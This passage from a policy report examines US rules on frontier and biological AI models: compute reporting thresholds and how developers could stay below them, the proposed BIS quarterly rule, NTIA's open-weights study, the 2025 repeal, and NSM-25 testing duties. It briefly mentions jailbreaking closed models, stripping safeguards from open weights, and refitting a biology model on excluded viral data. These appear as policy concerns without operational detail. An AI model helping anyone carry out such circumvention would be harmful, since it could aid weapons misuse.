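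Counts since then are incomplete. Epoch's list of models above 10^25 operations, which stops around the middle of 2025, has 33 entries. Only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have figures above 10^26, and the Claude figure is a speculative estimate. Epoch projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. These projections extrapolate from past spending and model releases, so they cannot be used to determine how many models have crossed that line by December 2026.

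Leading developers have mostly stopped publishing the figures needed to calculate training compute. When those figures are missing, Epoch estimates compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and its estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Outsiders therefore often cannot tell whether a model near the threshold exceeds it, but the developer can, which is some justification for a rule that relies on developers to report.

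Compute data are even scarcer for biological models. In a 2026 catalogue of 1,196 such models, Epoch AI found compute figures for only a small subset, and the largest were around 10^24 operations. Growth in training compute has also slowed. Early in 2024, Epoch AI estimated that compute had grown eight to ten times a year over the previous six years, but it later found that compute for the leading protein language models had grown about 3.7 times a year since 2021.

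### Getting the skill without the operations

Models need less training compute to reach a given dangerous capability as researchers find better training methods and data, so a model below a fixed compute threshold this year may do what required a model above it two years ago. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

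A developer can also, deliberately or out of indifference, build a capable model that falls below the compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe four ways to do this. A company can fine-tune another developer's smaller model, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. It can reuse an existing model, for instance through distillation, the training of a small model on a large one's answers. It can enlarge a trained model and continue training it. Or it can use more compute when people run the model, letting it work through a problem at length or try many answers and keep the best.

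Distillation poses a particular problem for weight security. If Calder distils its model into one a twentieth of the size that keeps most of the skill at planning an attack, the small model might fall below the reporting threshold. Calder would then owe no report about how it protects the weights, even though the smaller file would be easier to steal and cheaper for a thief to run.

The compute used to run a model also makes training compute a weaker guide to what a thief could do with stolen weights. A developer decides how long its model may work on a customer's question, but a thief with the weights can decide this for itself, and a state with large data centres could let the model work for much longer. The model's usefulness to the thief therefore depends partly on the thief's own chips, which the order did not count.

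*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds reinforcement learning to this list. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Both reinforcement learning and compute at the time of use have become more important relative to pre-training, the initial stage of learning to predict text. The order referred to all the computing power used to train a model, which includes reinforcement learning, so this objection applies less to the order than to the usual formula, 6 × N × D. That formula covers only pre-training, so a company that relied on it could undercount.

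*The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for a compute threshold to work. Training an advanced model must require a large, monitored cluster, and models below the threshold must be harmless. Developers could undermine the first condition by spreading one training run over many smaller sites. The order's threshold for clusters covered machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", so a distributed network might contain no reportable cluster. The threshold for models would still have applied, since it counted operations wherever they took place, but officials would have been less likely to notice a company that did not report.

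The biology threshold also had a gap, because it covered only models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. Epoch pointed out that a model trained with 10^25 operations typically uses around ten trillion tokens. A developer could include every known protein sequence, about seven billion of them, and biology would still be a minority of the data. The developer would not have to report the model, even though its training compute was a hundred times the biology threshold. Meta's Galactica, which was trained mainly on scientific text but also on protein databases, was an early, smaller example.

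### What a first filter is good for

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these objections and defend thresholds only as a way to choose which developers to question. *Beyond Training* (2026), which is about the compute models use after training, still calls thresholds a useful pre-screen for models that may be highly capable. Under the 2023 order, the evidence about weapons was to come from the red-team results.

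Decent evidence supports using compute as a stand-in for capability in language models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* combined scores from many benchmarks into a few measures of general capability. Within a family of models with the same training recipe, the main measure rose in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit), so each tenfold increase in compute produced about the same improvement. But different families convert compute into capability at different rates, and the steady trend within a family gives no reason to treat 10^26 as the point where a model starts to be dangerous.

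The alternatives have problems too. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) observes that regulators can measure training compute reliably, though it may track risk badly, and that records of how people use a released model track risk well but may be hard to collect. Usage records also come too late to help prevent theft, which can happen before release. The same paper mentions hybrid thresholds that combine compute with test results. These seem the most promising option. A low compute threshold could determine which companies the rules cover, and test results could then determine how much each company has to do.

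How accurate a compute threshold needs to be depends on what it requires of companies. If a company with a harmless model exceeds the threshold and has to write a report, the mistake wastes some staff time. The mistake would be far more expensive if the company had to defend the model against a foreign intelligence service. The order's 10^26 threshold was therefore a reasonable trigger for requiring companies to describe their security, but it would be a much weaker basis for requiring them to secure their models, unless the models were first tested for weapons capability.

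Missing a dangerous model because it falls below the compute threshold is harder to correct than flagging a harmless one above it, because nobody is required to examine models below the threshold. This problem is particularly difficult in biology.

### Compute and skill in biology

Rivera's comparison of two protein tools casts doubt on the 10^23-operation threshold. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules, is just above it. RFdiffusion designs proteins that don't exist in nature, which Rivera considers potentially more hazardous, but its 2.14 × 10^20 operations put it nearly 500 times below the threshold. Rivera also cites results from ProteinGym, a public benchmark for predicting how mutations change a protein. GEMME, a model with only a few simple parameters, ranked tenth of 72 and beat some much larger protein language models.

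A few examples don't establish that compute is irrelevant, but others have reached similar conclusions from wider reading. Epoch reported in 2026 that compute does not appear to be the main bottleneck for biological AI and might matter even less for misuse. The supply and quality of data seem to matter more. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* (Aharony, 2026) likewise finds that in several classes of biological model, larger models do not consistently outperform smaller ones.

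The ESM Cambrian protein models are evidence on the other side. According to Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian*, they improved steadily with the logarithm of compute at predicting which parts of a folded protein touch (R² of 0.99), with no levelling off up to 6 billion parameters. In the previous family, ESM2, the gains from size had tailed off. Between the two, the developers enlarged the training set from about 50 million sequences to about 2.8 billion. Probably both camps are right, and added compute improves a model's skill in biology more when there is new data to train on.

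A model's capability also depends heavily on which data it is trained on. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compared protein models trained with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At every size, the models trained without viral proteins were worse at filling in hidden parts of them. Those with at least 150 million parameters were also worse at predicting contacts within viral proteins, and those with at least 650 million were worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations. Their performance on other proteins held up well. The damage grew with model size, so extra compute did not make up for the missing data.

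Two models trained with identical compute can differ sharply in what they know about viruses, and a threshold that counts only operations does not capture that difference. Evo 2 exceeds the biology threshold by a factor of 22 even though its developers left certain viral sequences out of its training, while a far smaller model trained on viruses would fall below it. But a thief with Evo 2's weights could restore some of the missing knowledge. Rivera reports that somebody did so with the first Evo model soon after its release by fine-tuning it on viruses of the excluded kind.

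A regulator could look at training data instead of compute. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes sorting biological data into hazard levels, with tighter controls on the higher ones. A law could use those levels to require a report on any model, whatever its size, that is trained on the most hazardous data. Developers know what data they will use before training begins, as they do with compute, and the data is much more closely connected to biological weapons.

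Rivera would rather test for dangerous capabilities directly, but admits that few suitable tests exist for biological design tools, whose inputs and outputs vary too much for one general test. Aharony also complains about the lack of published measurements. The protein benchmarks above measure scientific skill, but it is still largely unknown how much of that skill would help someone make a weapon.

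### The number survives without its biology line

Later measures kept the 10^26 threshold. The January 2025 export rule applied it to closed weights. California's SB 53 and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, use it to define a frontier model. Neither the California law nor the bill sets a separate, lower threshold for biology.

The bill answers some of the criticism by counting the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes that a developer makes to an earlier model. It has no similar provision for compute used to run the model, and it does not clearly add the compute used to train a large model to the total for a small one distilled from it.

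Its definition also excludes specialised biology models. A frontier model has to be a foundation model, trained on a broad data set and "designed for generality of output". A protein model would probably fail those requirements even if it were trained with 10^27 operations. European rules have a similar effect. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language. That threshold matches the American one for biology models, but Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the language requirement excludes ESM3.

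The bill doesn't explain the omission, but there are several defensible reasons for it. The biology threshold was a poor guide to danger, as Rivera's examples show. It also affected universities, which produce most of the biological models in Epoch's catalogue. And requiring developers to secure weights would often have been pointless because the weights were already public. In early 2024, Epoch found that the vast majority of the biological sequence models it had collected were free to download, though only about 23% of the models in its broader 2026 catalogue had open weights.

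Concern has also moved towards general models that can operate specialised ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes risks that arise when frontier systems and biological tools work together. For example, a general model could choose a small design tool, run it and explain the results to somebody who couldn't have used it alone. A threshold of 10^26 might cover the general model, but it would miss the tool, which a specialist could run without the general model.

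The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it. That restriction makes much more sense for limiting paperwork, since Epoch expects hundreds of models above 10^26 operations by 2030, than for tracking weapons capability. The bill tells officials to consider better algorithms when they set the threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations.

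The FRONTIER Act seems to make little use of compute as a stand-in for weapons capability. The 2023 order defined the models it covered by their capability and used compute as a provisional way to find them. The bill instead defines models by compute and generality, then requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, including CBRN weapons. A company is therefore covered if its model is above 10^26 operations and not covered if it is below, however harmless or dangerous the model is.

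## 2024 to January 2025: the reporting duty in practice and its repeal

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, the Commerce Department sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) reports that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the plan at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

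The trade association SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, later asked the department to revise some of the survey's questions. Its complaints suggest that the department asked for benchmark scores and results of dangerous-capability tests. The department also seems to have asked when a company would pause development, and whether outside evaluators could judge a model fit for release.

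Officials mostly talked about the tests. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) singled out safety test results as the vital information that companies now had to share. In October, the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) listed red-team results, training plans and large computing clusters among the things companies had reported. Neither summary mentions weight security, although the order required companies to report on it. The public therefore has little idea what the government learned about weight security.

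### The proposed quarterly rule

The survey covered one point in time, but the order called for reports "on an ongoing basis". So in September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024).

Under the proposal, a company would email BIS every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, acquiring a computing cluster above the order's threshold, or planning to do either within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. If BIS found the answers incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop emailing BIS.

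The proposal repeated the order's language on weights almost word for word. The listed topics were only a minimum, so BIS could also have asked, for example, how many employees were able to copy the files. But the proposal set no standard that the answers had to meet, so Calder could still have kept its third copy on the office server.

BIS explained most of these questions in terms of military supply, probably because it was relying on the Defense Production Act. It argued that defense manufacturers would need AI models and that the government had to know which models were secure enough to build into their products. In that passage, BIS worried mainly that an enemy might disable or manipulate a model. It discussed theft later, in a passage on adversaries and non-state actors using models to develop weapons, where it said the reports would help officials decide whether safeguards against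 theft were adequate.

The proposal left out the lower threshold for biology, so a biological model would have triggered a report only at the general threshold. BIS said it would deal with models trained mainly on biological sequences in "a separate survey", but it does not appear to have issued one before the order ended. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) nevertheless presented the rule as covering tests for help with all four kinds of CBRN weapon.

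### What commenters objected to

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds and that the reports would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), SIIA, and *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) all called this too low. The Chamber wanted annual reports, while SIIA and CCIA would have accepted reports twice a year. None of them offered its own estimate. Even if BIS's estimate was ten times too low, the work would have occupied about 25 full-time employees across some of the richest companies in the world.

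Their complaint about email was stronger. SIIA warned that encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a separate email does not protect the attachment from someone who can read the inbox. Hackers had already broken into Raimondo's email once. CCIA asked BIS to explain how it would protect the reports, and all three groups wanted them exempt from public-records requests. The Defense Production Act already restricted disclosure of the reports, but that restriction would not have prevented hacking.

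The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market group, asked BIS to withdraw the rule, calling it an abuse of emergency powers and objecting that the reporting had no end date. The foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte had pressed Raimondo on the legal basis in June, saying that the companies had nothing to do with the defence supply chain. Raimondo replied that AI, chips and drones now matter to defence as tanks and missiles do. Her point about modern war is fair, but it doesn't show that the Act allows permanent reporting.

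Other commenters thought the rule should do more. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, asked for fuller reports on red-teaming and a confidential channel for employees to contact the government. Such a channel could have helped with weight security, since an engineer at Calder might mention the office server even if the company left it out of its report.

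BIS never made the rule final. Comments closed on 11 October 2024, a little over three months before the change of president.

### Weights that anyone can download

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology think tank, argued that questions about who owns, possesses and protects the weights make little sense for an open-source model, which many people may have built together and anyone can copy. Changing the reporting schedule would not fix this problem.

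A model that helped beginners make weapons still met the order's definition after its developer published the weights. Publication even made the model fit the definition better, because anyone could then try the easy modifications that section 3(k) mentions.

Suppose Calder publishes its model's weights. The reporting duty would still require it to say who possesses the weights and how it protects them. Calder would comply by answering truthfully that it doesn't know who possesses them and that it doesn't protect them.

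A report could still be useful before the weights are published, because somebody who steals them early gets a head start and may get a version from before the developer removed dangerous knowledge. Once the weights are public, only the report's test results and plans for the next model are useful.

Open weights would have been harder to handle under a duty to secure weights than they were under a duty to report. Exempting published models would have let a company avoid the cost of guarding a dangerous model by publishing its weights, while including published models would have amounted to a ban on publication. The order avoided this choice by telling the Commerce Department to study open weights, and NTIA, the department's telecommunications office, took on the study.

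### How NTIA weighed the risk

NTIA received 332 public comments and published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. The report assesses marginal risk, meaning the risk that publishing weights adds to what already exists. A risk counted only if it was greater than the risk from comparable models with private weights, from other technology such as search engines, and from AI models too small to meet the order's definition. It also had to come from future releases and add to the risk from weights already public.

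Comparing a new model with weights already public is sensible, because nobody can recall those weights. But if each release adds only a little risk, the comparison might never justify a restriction, however many releases follow. The order's own test for CBRN help has the same weakness. NTIA recognized part of this problem and warned that one unsafe open model doesn't make it wise to publish another.

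NTIA gave two main reasons why open weights might increase the risk from CBRN weapons. The first is that open weights reach people who could never build such a model or jailbreak a closed one. The second is that these people can remove the safeguards, train the model further on specialist data, and share the result without the developer knowing.

NTIA, however, stated that no current model, open or closed, gave any uplift on these tasks beyond what was already on the internet. That claim seems stronger than its evidence allowed, because in the same chapter NTIA called the comparison between open models, closed models and search engines unclear, and added that earlier tests may not have covered every open model. It had better support for its point that a would-be weapon maker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. It wanted future studies to treat chemical, biological, radiological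 and nuclear risks separately.

The order's definition was too narrow for the study partly because it left out small biological models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) noted that Evo, which can design DNA, RNA and proteins, had only 7 billion parameters, below the order's minimum size. NTIA agreed that sufficiently capable biological tools of any size belonged in the discussion. Size was also a poor guide to the capability of language models. Meta's Llama 3 8B beat the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, but only the older model met the minimum size.

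NTIA concluded that the evidence could not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It also argued that a ban would cut off the research needed to find out. NTIA admitted, however, that researchers mostly study models after release. Proof that a model is too dangerous to publish might therefore come only after its release.

### The monitoring NTIA recommended, and what became of it

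To get round this, NTIA's *Recommendations* proposed using the best closed models as an early warning, because open models were likely to gain the same abilities later. The government would encourage audits of those closed models, and require them where it had the authority. Officials would keep a list of specific risks, each with warning signs, a threshold and possible responses. When a warning sign crossed its threshold, they would consider acting. The strongest response was a complete ban on distributing a model. A milder one would let the public use the model on the developer's servers without downloading it.

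NTIA also wanted officials to measure the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Protecting a closed model's weights from theft keeps a weapons-related skill away from beginners only until somebody publishes another model with the same skill. If the runway is eight months, even perfect security would delay their access by about eight months. The delay might be longer if developers of open models filter out dangerous knowledge and nobody manages to put it back.

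NTIA itself said the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks. The recommendations also had no legal force, and the order had required only the report.

On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump revoked the order, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four months earlier. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4, a closed model, because it could not rule out that the model would seriously help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. This was the kind of early warning NTIA had in mind. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones, so an American ban on publication would not have covered them.

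The government has taken up part of NTIA's plan. In September 2025 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on performance, cost, security flaws and censorship. The comparison helps measure the runway in general skills, but not in weapons-related ones. No agency appears to have published the list of CBRN warning signs, thresholds and responses that NTIA recommended.

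### The repeal

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office through Executive Order 14148, which also cancelled dozens of Biden's other orders and memoranda. Its opening section criticises diversity programmes, border policy and climate rules but gives no reason specific to AI.

None of the reasons the Trump administration gave for the repeal dealt with stolen weights. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. On 23 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation and called for systems free of ideological bias. The White House said Biden's order had placed needless burdens on companies. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a paper on how a president could lawfully use the Defense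 Production Act for AI, traces Biden's order to worries about broad "societal harms".

Revoking the order immediately ended the reporting duty, the interim compute thresholds and the instruction behind the quarterly rule. BIS no longer had a reason to send its biology survey. The revocation did not undo what agencies had already done under the order, but Executive Order 14179 directed officials to review that work and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

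Much of the related policy survived the repeal, at least for a time. The AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, kept operating, and its voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not depend on the reporting duty. NIST's draft guidance on misuse, which treats model theft as one of the risks to manage, was still drawing comments in March 2025, including *Response to RFI on NIST AISI’s Draft Document* (2025) from EBRC, a consortium of engineering biologists. The January export rule on model weights had its own legal basis and lasted until May. The framework for screening DNA orders also outlived the executive order, though in May 2025 Trump told the White House science office to revise or replace it.

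Before the repeal, the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) had made the main argument against it, that the reports would show BIS the state and safety of the industry. The comment also urged Congress to authorize the reports explicitly. Congress didn't, so the president could end them without legislation.

The government lost a source of information through the repeal, but no model's weights lost protection, because the order had never required any. The timing was bad because Grok-3 passed the general threshold just after the repeal. In September 2024, BIS had noted that all or virtually all models in use were below that threshold.

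After the repeal, the Bureau of Industry and Security also kept its power to require companies to answer its questions. It uses that power to survey other industries under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, through an older order that Trump left in place. It could send AI developers new questions about their weights without waiting for Congress.

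## October 2024: the National Security Memorandum assigns weapons testing and theft prevention separately

Section 4.8 of Executive Order 14110 called for a memorandum on AI and national security, which President Biden signed on 24 October 2024 as NSM-25. It remained in force after President Trump repealed the order. NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covers both the weapons capability of AI models and the theft of AI technology. But it addresses foreign spying in section 3.2 and testing in section 3.3, assigns the two jobs to largely different officials, and does not connect them.

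Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, counted more than 80 compulsory assignments in the memorandum, all for government agencies. Most of the text is public, but officials said in the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power* (2024) that a classified annex deals mainly with threats from adversaries, so the annex may contain more about theft.

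### Who tests for what

One official described the memorandum as a formal charter for the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. It made the institute the main contact for AI developers and put it in charge of voluntary, unclassified tests of models before and after release. Those tests were to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and models that act on their own. The memorandum gave the Energy Department responsibility for nuclear and radiological risk, and the National Security Agency responsibility for classified tests of hacking ability.

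| Task | Agency | Days allowed | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop classified tests of help with hacking | National Security Agency | 120 | 21 February 2025 |
| Develop tests of nuclear and radiological risk | Energy | 120 | 21 February 2025 |
| Pursue tests of at least two frontier models before release, including for help with chemical and biological weapons | AI Safety Institute | 180 | 22 April 2025 |
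| Issue guidance for developers on measuring and managing these risks | AI Safety Institute | 180 | 22 April 2025 |
| Complete first nuclear and radiological evaluations | Energy | 180 | 22 April 2025 |
| Write a roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests | Energy, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute | 210 | 22 May 2025 |
| Start a pilot project able to run those classified tests | Energy | 270 | 21 July 2025 |
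| Send the president a first annual report on test results | AI Safety Institute and Energy, separately | 270 | 21 July 2025 |

Some of the memorandum's other tasks were due within 30 days. Roll Call's *Biden's AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024) reports that observers attributed the short deadlines to the pace of the technology.

The 2023 order had treated CBRN as one category, and the memorandum split it up. That is sensible, since few people can judge answers about both plutonium and anthrax. But while the Department of Energy was clearly in charge of nuclear and radiological testing, nobody was clearly in charge of classified chemical and biological testing. Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2024), in *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government’s Role in AI Development*, describe Homeland Security as responsible for chemical and biological threats, but the memorandum gives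 it a supporting role, which was to help judge whether a proposed test was feasible, interpret the results and advise other agencies. In *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), the Department of Energy says its job is to "lead" on nuclear and radiological risk and to "coordinate" on chemical and biological threats.

The memorandum also dropped the order's reference to non-experts. The institute was to find out whether a model could "accelerate development of biological and/or chemical weapons", so help that only a trained weapons scientist could use would count. The Department of Energy had to test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning or other changes that could make them more capable. Someone who stole the weights could make the same changes. The institute's instructions on chemical and biological weapons do not require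 it to test modified models.

The memorandum set no compute threshold either. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge, judged by public benchmarks or similar assessments. A specialised biology model would not qualify. The roadmap might still cover one, since it was to address "advanced AI models", a term the memorandum does not define. For biology tools, officials relied more on publication norms. The National Science Foundation was to bring universities and journals together to write voluntary standards for publishing biological and chemical models and data. Agencies that released their own models trained on such data had to follow the institute's safety guidance where feasible, but private developers did not have to.

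### Why some of the tests had to be secret

Only someone who knows a nuclear weapon's real design can judge whether an AI model has described a feature of it correctly. That knowledge is Restricted Data, nuclear weapons information that federal law controls from the moment it exists. The memorandum therefore directed the Department of Energy to build facilities that could run tests using Restricted Data and classified intelligence about threats. Even a test result can reveal a secret, because a developer who learns that its model answered correctly then knows the answer.

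Chemistry and biology have no equivalent of Restricted Data, and much of the relevant science is in journals. The case for secrecy in these fields rests more on what test questions and results would reveal when taken together. A good test concentrates on the steps where people trying to make weapons get stuck, so its questions could show an attacker where to focus. Some questions may also draw on intelligence about what a particular group is attempting. A table showing which models helped most, and with what, would also be useful to an attacker.

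Classified testing makes model weights harder to secure, because the model has to be moved to a classified facility. If a company hands over its weights for a test, there is another copy to protect. The memorandum directed the Department of Energy to work out the technical and legal means of moving companies' proprietary models to these facilities quickly and securely.

Secret work on biological and chemical weapons can also look like a weapons programme. The United States is bound by the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which ban developing these weapons but allow defensive research, so whether an experiment is legal depends largely on its purpose. In a realistic test, government scientists in a closed laboratory might ask the best available model how to make a pathogen more dangerous, then check whether its suggestions would work. A foreign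 intelligence service that heard about this test would have trouble distinguishing it from the first stage of a weapons programme, and its government might start its own programme in response.

The roadmap had to consider safeguards against this misunderstanding, but the memorandum does not specify any. Testers could stop at written plans, use harmless stand-in organisms or invite allies to observe, though each would make the test less realistic or less secret.

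Nuclear evaluations of AI models raise less suspicion than chemical or biological ones, because the United States openly has nuclear weapons. This may partly explain why the Department of Energy had a deadline for completing its first nuclear evaluations, while the classified chemical and biological work had deadlines only for a roadmap and a pilot project.

### Protection from foreign spies

Section 3.2 states that foreign states "almost certainly" want to obtain American AI and use it for their own purposes. It lists research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and cyber espionage as methods that competitors have used before. National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had 90 days to recommend changes to the government's intelligence priorities that would help it better identify foreign threats to AI companies and chip makers. The intelligence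 office also had 180 days to identify critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most likely ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. Agencies then had to take appropriate steps to reduce those risks.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made this sound more definite when he announced the memorandum. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), he said that it made threats to the AI sector a "top-tier intelligence priority", which would bring more money and staff. He also said it directed officials to give developers timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information. The White House's fact sheet from the same day, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), repeats that promise, but the public text of section 3.2 only commits the government to provide "appropriate Government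 assistance" where necessary. The firmer instruction may be in the classified annex. Section 3.3 directs several security agencies to publish unclassified guidance on AI vulnerabilities where appropriate, but developers could ignore that guidance.

The memorandum names model weights only in its definitions. It defines a "critical technical artifact" as information that would make a model's capabilities substantially cheaper to recreate, obtain or use if someone other than the developer had it. With today's technology, model weights qualify, and training data and code do in some cases. Section 3.2 uses the term in a general warning about foreign efforts to get American intellectual property. It also instructs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies and stakes in them, to consider, as appropriate, whether a deal would give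 a foreign actor access to such artifacts.

This instruction had some force because the committee can attach conditions to a deal and the president can block one. If a foreign fund wanted a stake in Calder, the committee could require that the fund's staff have no access to the weights. But the committee can act only when there is a deal to review, so it cannot stop hackers from stealing the weights.

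The definition also depends on how much a thief would save by stealing the model, regardless of the damage the model could do. An expensive model with no biological capability would qualify, and its weights would get the same treatment as those of a model that could help design a pathogen.

The focus on foreign threats leaves out some of the thieves who matter most for CBRN risk. The think tank CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* describes a 2022 break-in at the chip designer Nvidia, in which criminals stole source code, information about chip designs, and the usernames and passwords of more than 71,000 employees. A foreign gang might count as a "foreign actor" under parts of section 3.2, but an American engineer who posted a model's weights online out of spite would not.

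### What a dangerous result set off

Suppose Calder volunteers its model for testing, and the AI Safety Institute confirms that the model can help untrained people plan a biological attack. The institute would tell Calder and suggest ways to reduce the risk before release. It would also inform the national security adviser and, where appropriate, other agencies. In its annual report to the president, it would summarise the finding and say whether it thought Calder needed to act on it.

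Calder would have no duty to follow the advice. It could release the model the next day without changing its security. The memorandum allows the institute to make any recommendation about reducing the risk, so the institute could recommend better protection for the weights, but it would not have to. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) covers each of the biological provisions and lists tests, guidance, screening tools and publishing standards, but no measure to protect a developer's model from theft.

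For nuclear and radiological testing, the Department of Energy's annual report had to include a recommendation on whether "corrective action" was necessary, including action to safeguard Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which has criminal penalties. This is the closest the public text comes to connecting a test result with security. But the memorandum required only a recommendation to the president, and it had no equivalent requirement for chemical or biological weapons.

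The national security adviser could have connected weapons testing to theft prevention, because the adviser would receive the test results and the adviser's staff helped review the intelligence priorities. After learning about Calder's model, the adviser could have asked intelligence agencies to watch for attempts to steal it and the FBI to brief the company. Officials may well have intended something like this, but the memorandum's public text does not require it.

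### For and against a voluntary approach

The memorandum could not have bound companies without a separate legal power such as the Defense Production Act. A reporter on the press call asked whether the administration wanted to make the companies' voluntary commitments binding. An official pointed to proposals in Congress and said the memorandum was about commitments the government itself could make.

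There were also practical reasons to prefer cooperation. Sullivan stressed that private companies were leading the development of AI. Officials needed access to those companies' models, and probably help from their engineers to test them well. A company that expects a bad result to cost it money has a reason to share as little as the law allows. The tests were also immature, which is presumably why the institute and Energy had to report every year on whether their methods were adequate. Penalties would have punished some companies for random errors in the tests.

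The institute had already signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, FedScoop noted, which gave it a working arrangement to build on. Parrish and colleagues report that the trade association ITI praised the institute's prominent role. In January 2025, Shaw suggested that the Trump administration might keep most of the testing provisions because they put no obligations on companies.

The main objection to relying on voluntary action is that a developer could refuse testing. The target of testing two models was "subject to private sector cooperation", so the most worrying companies might be the ones that refused, leaving officials with less information about them than about others. Voluntary action is also less suited to preventing theft than to finding out what a model can do. A developer whose weights are stolen suffers commercially, but most of the harm from a biological attack would fall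 on other people. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little on security, even if it knows from testing exactly how dangerous its model is.

Sullivan argued that safety standards speed up the adoption of a technology, as they did on the early railroads by letting trains run faster. The railroad example supports having standards, but it is an awkward case for voluntary ones because Congress made air brakes and automatic couplers compulsory on American trains in 1893.

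Voluntary testing was probably the right choice in October 2024, given the state of the tests and the president's limited powers. The lack of any follow-up on security is harder to defend. The president could have ordered the National Security Agency or the FBI to offer a security review to every developer whose model gave a dangerous result. Such an order would have bound only the agencies, and developers could still have declined the review.

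### Which deadlines officials met

The American Institute of Physics pointed out that most of the memorandum's deadlines fell after Biden left office, as did every deadline in the table above. The AI Safety Institute seems to have met its target of two models early. With its British counterpart, it published results from pre-release tests of an Anthropic model in November 2024 and an OpenAI model in December, although Anthropic had released its model two days before Biden signed the memorandum. The AI Safety Institute does not appear to have finalized its draft guidance for developers by the April deadline.

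In November 2024 the institute also set up a testing taskforce, TRAINS, which the memorandum had not specifically required. The Department of Commerce said the taskforce would cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear security, among other subjects. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, so the taskforce at least put the people responsible for different weapons in the same group.

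Much of the rest is not public. Shaw expected the White House to finish its recommendations on intelligence priorities before Trump's inauguration, but such priorities are largely secret. There is no public sign of the roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests, though the agencies may have written it, since they only had to share it with the national security adviser.

### From review to replacement

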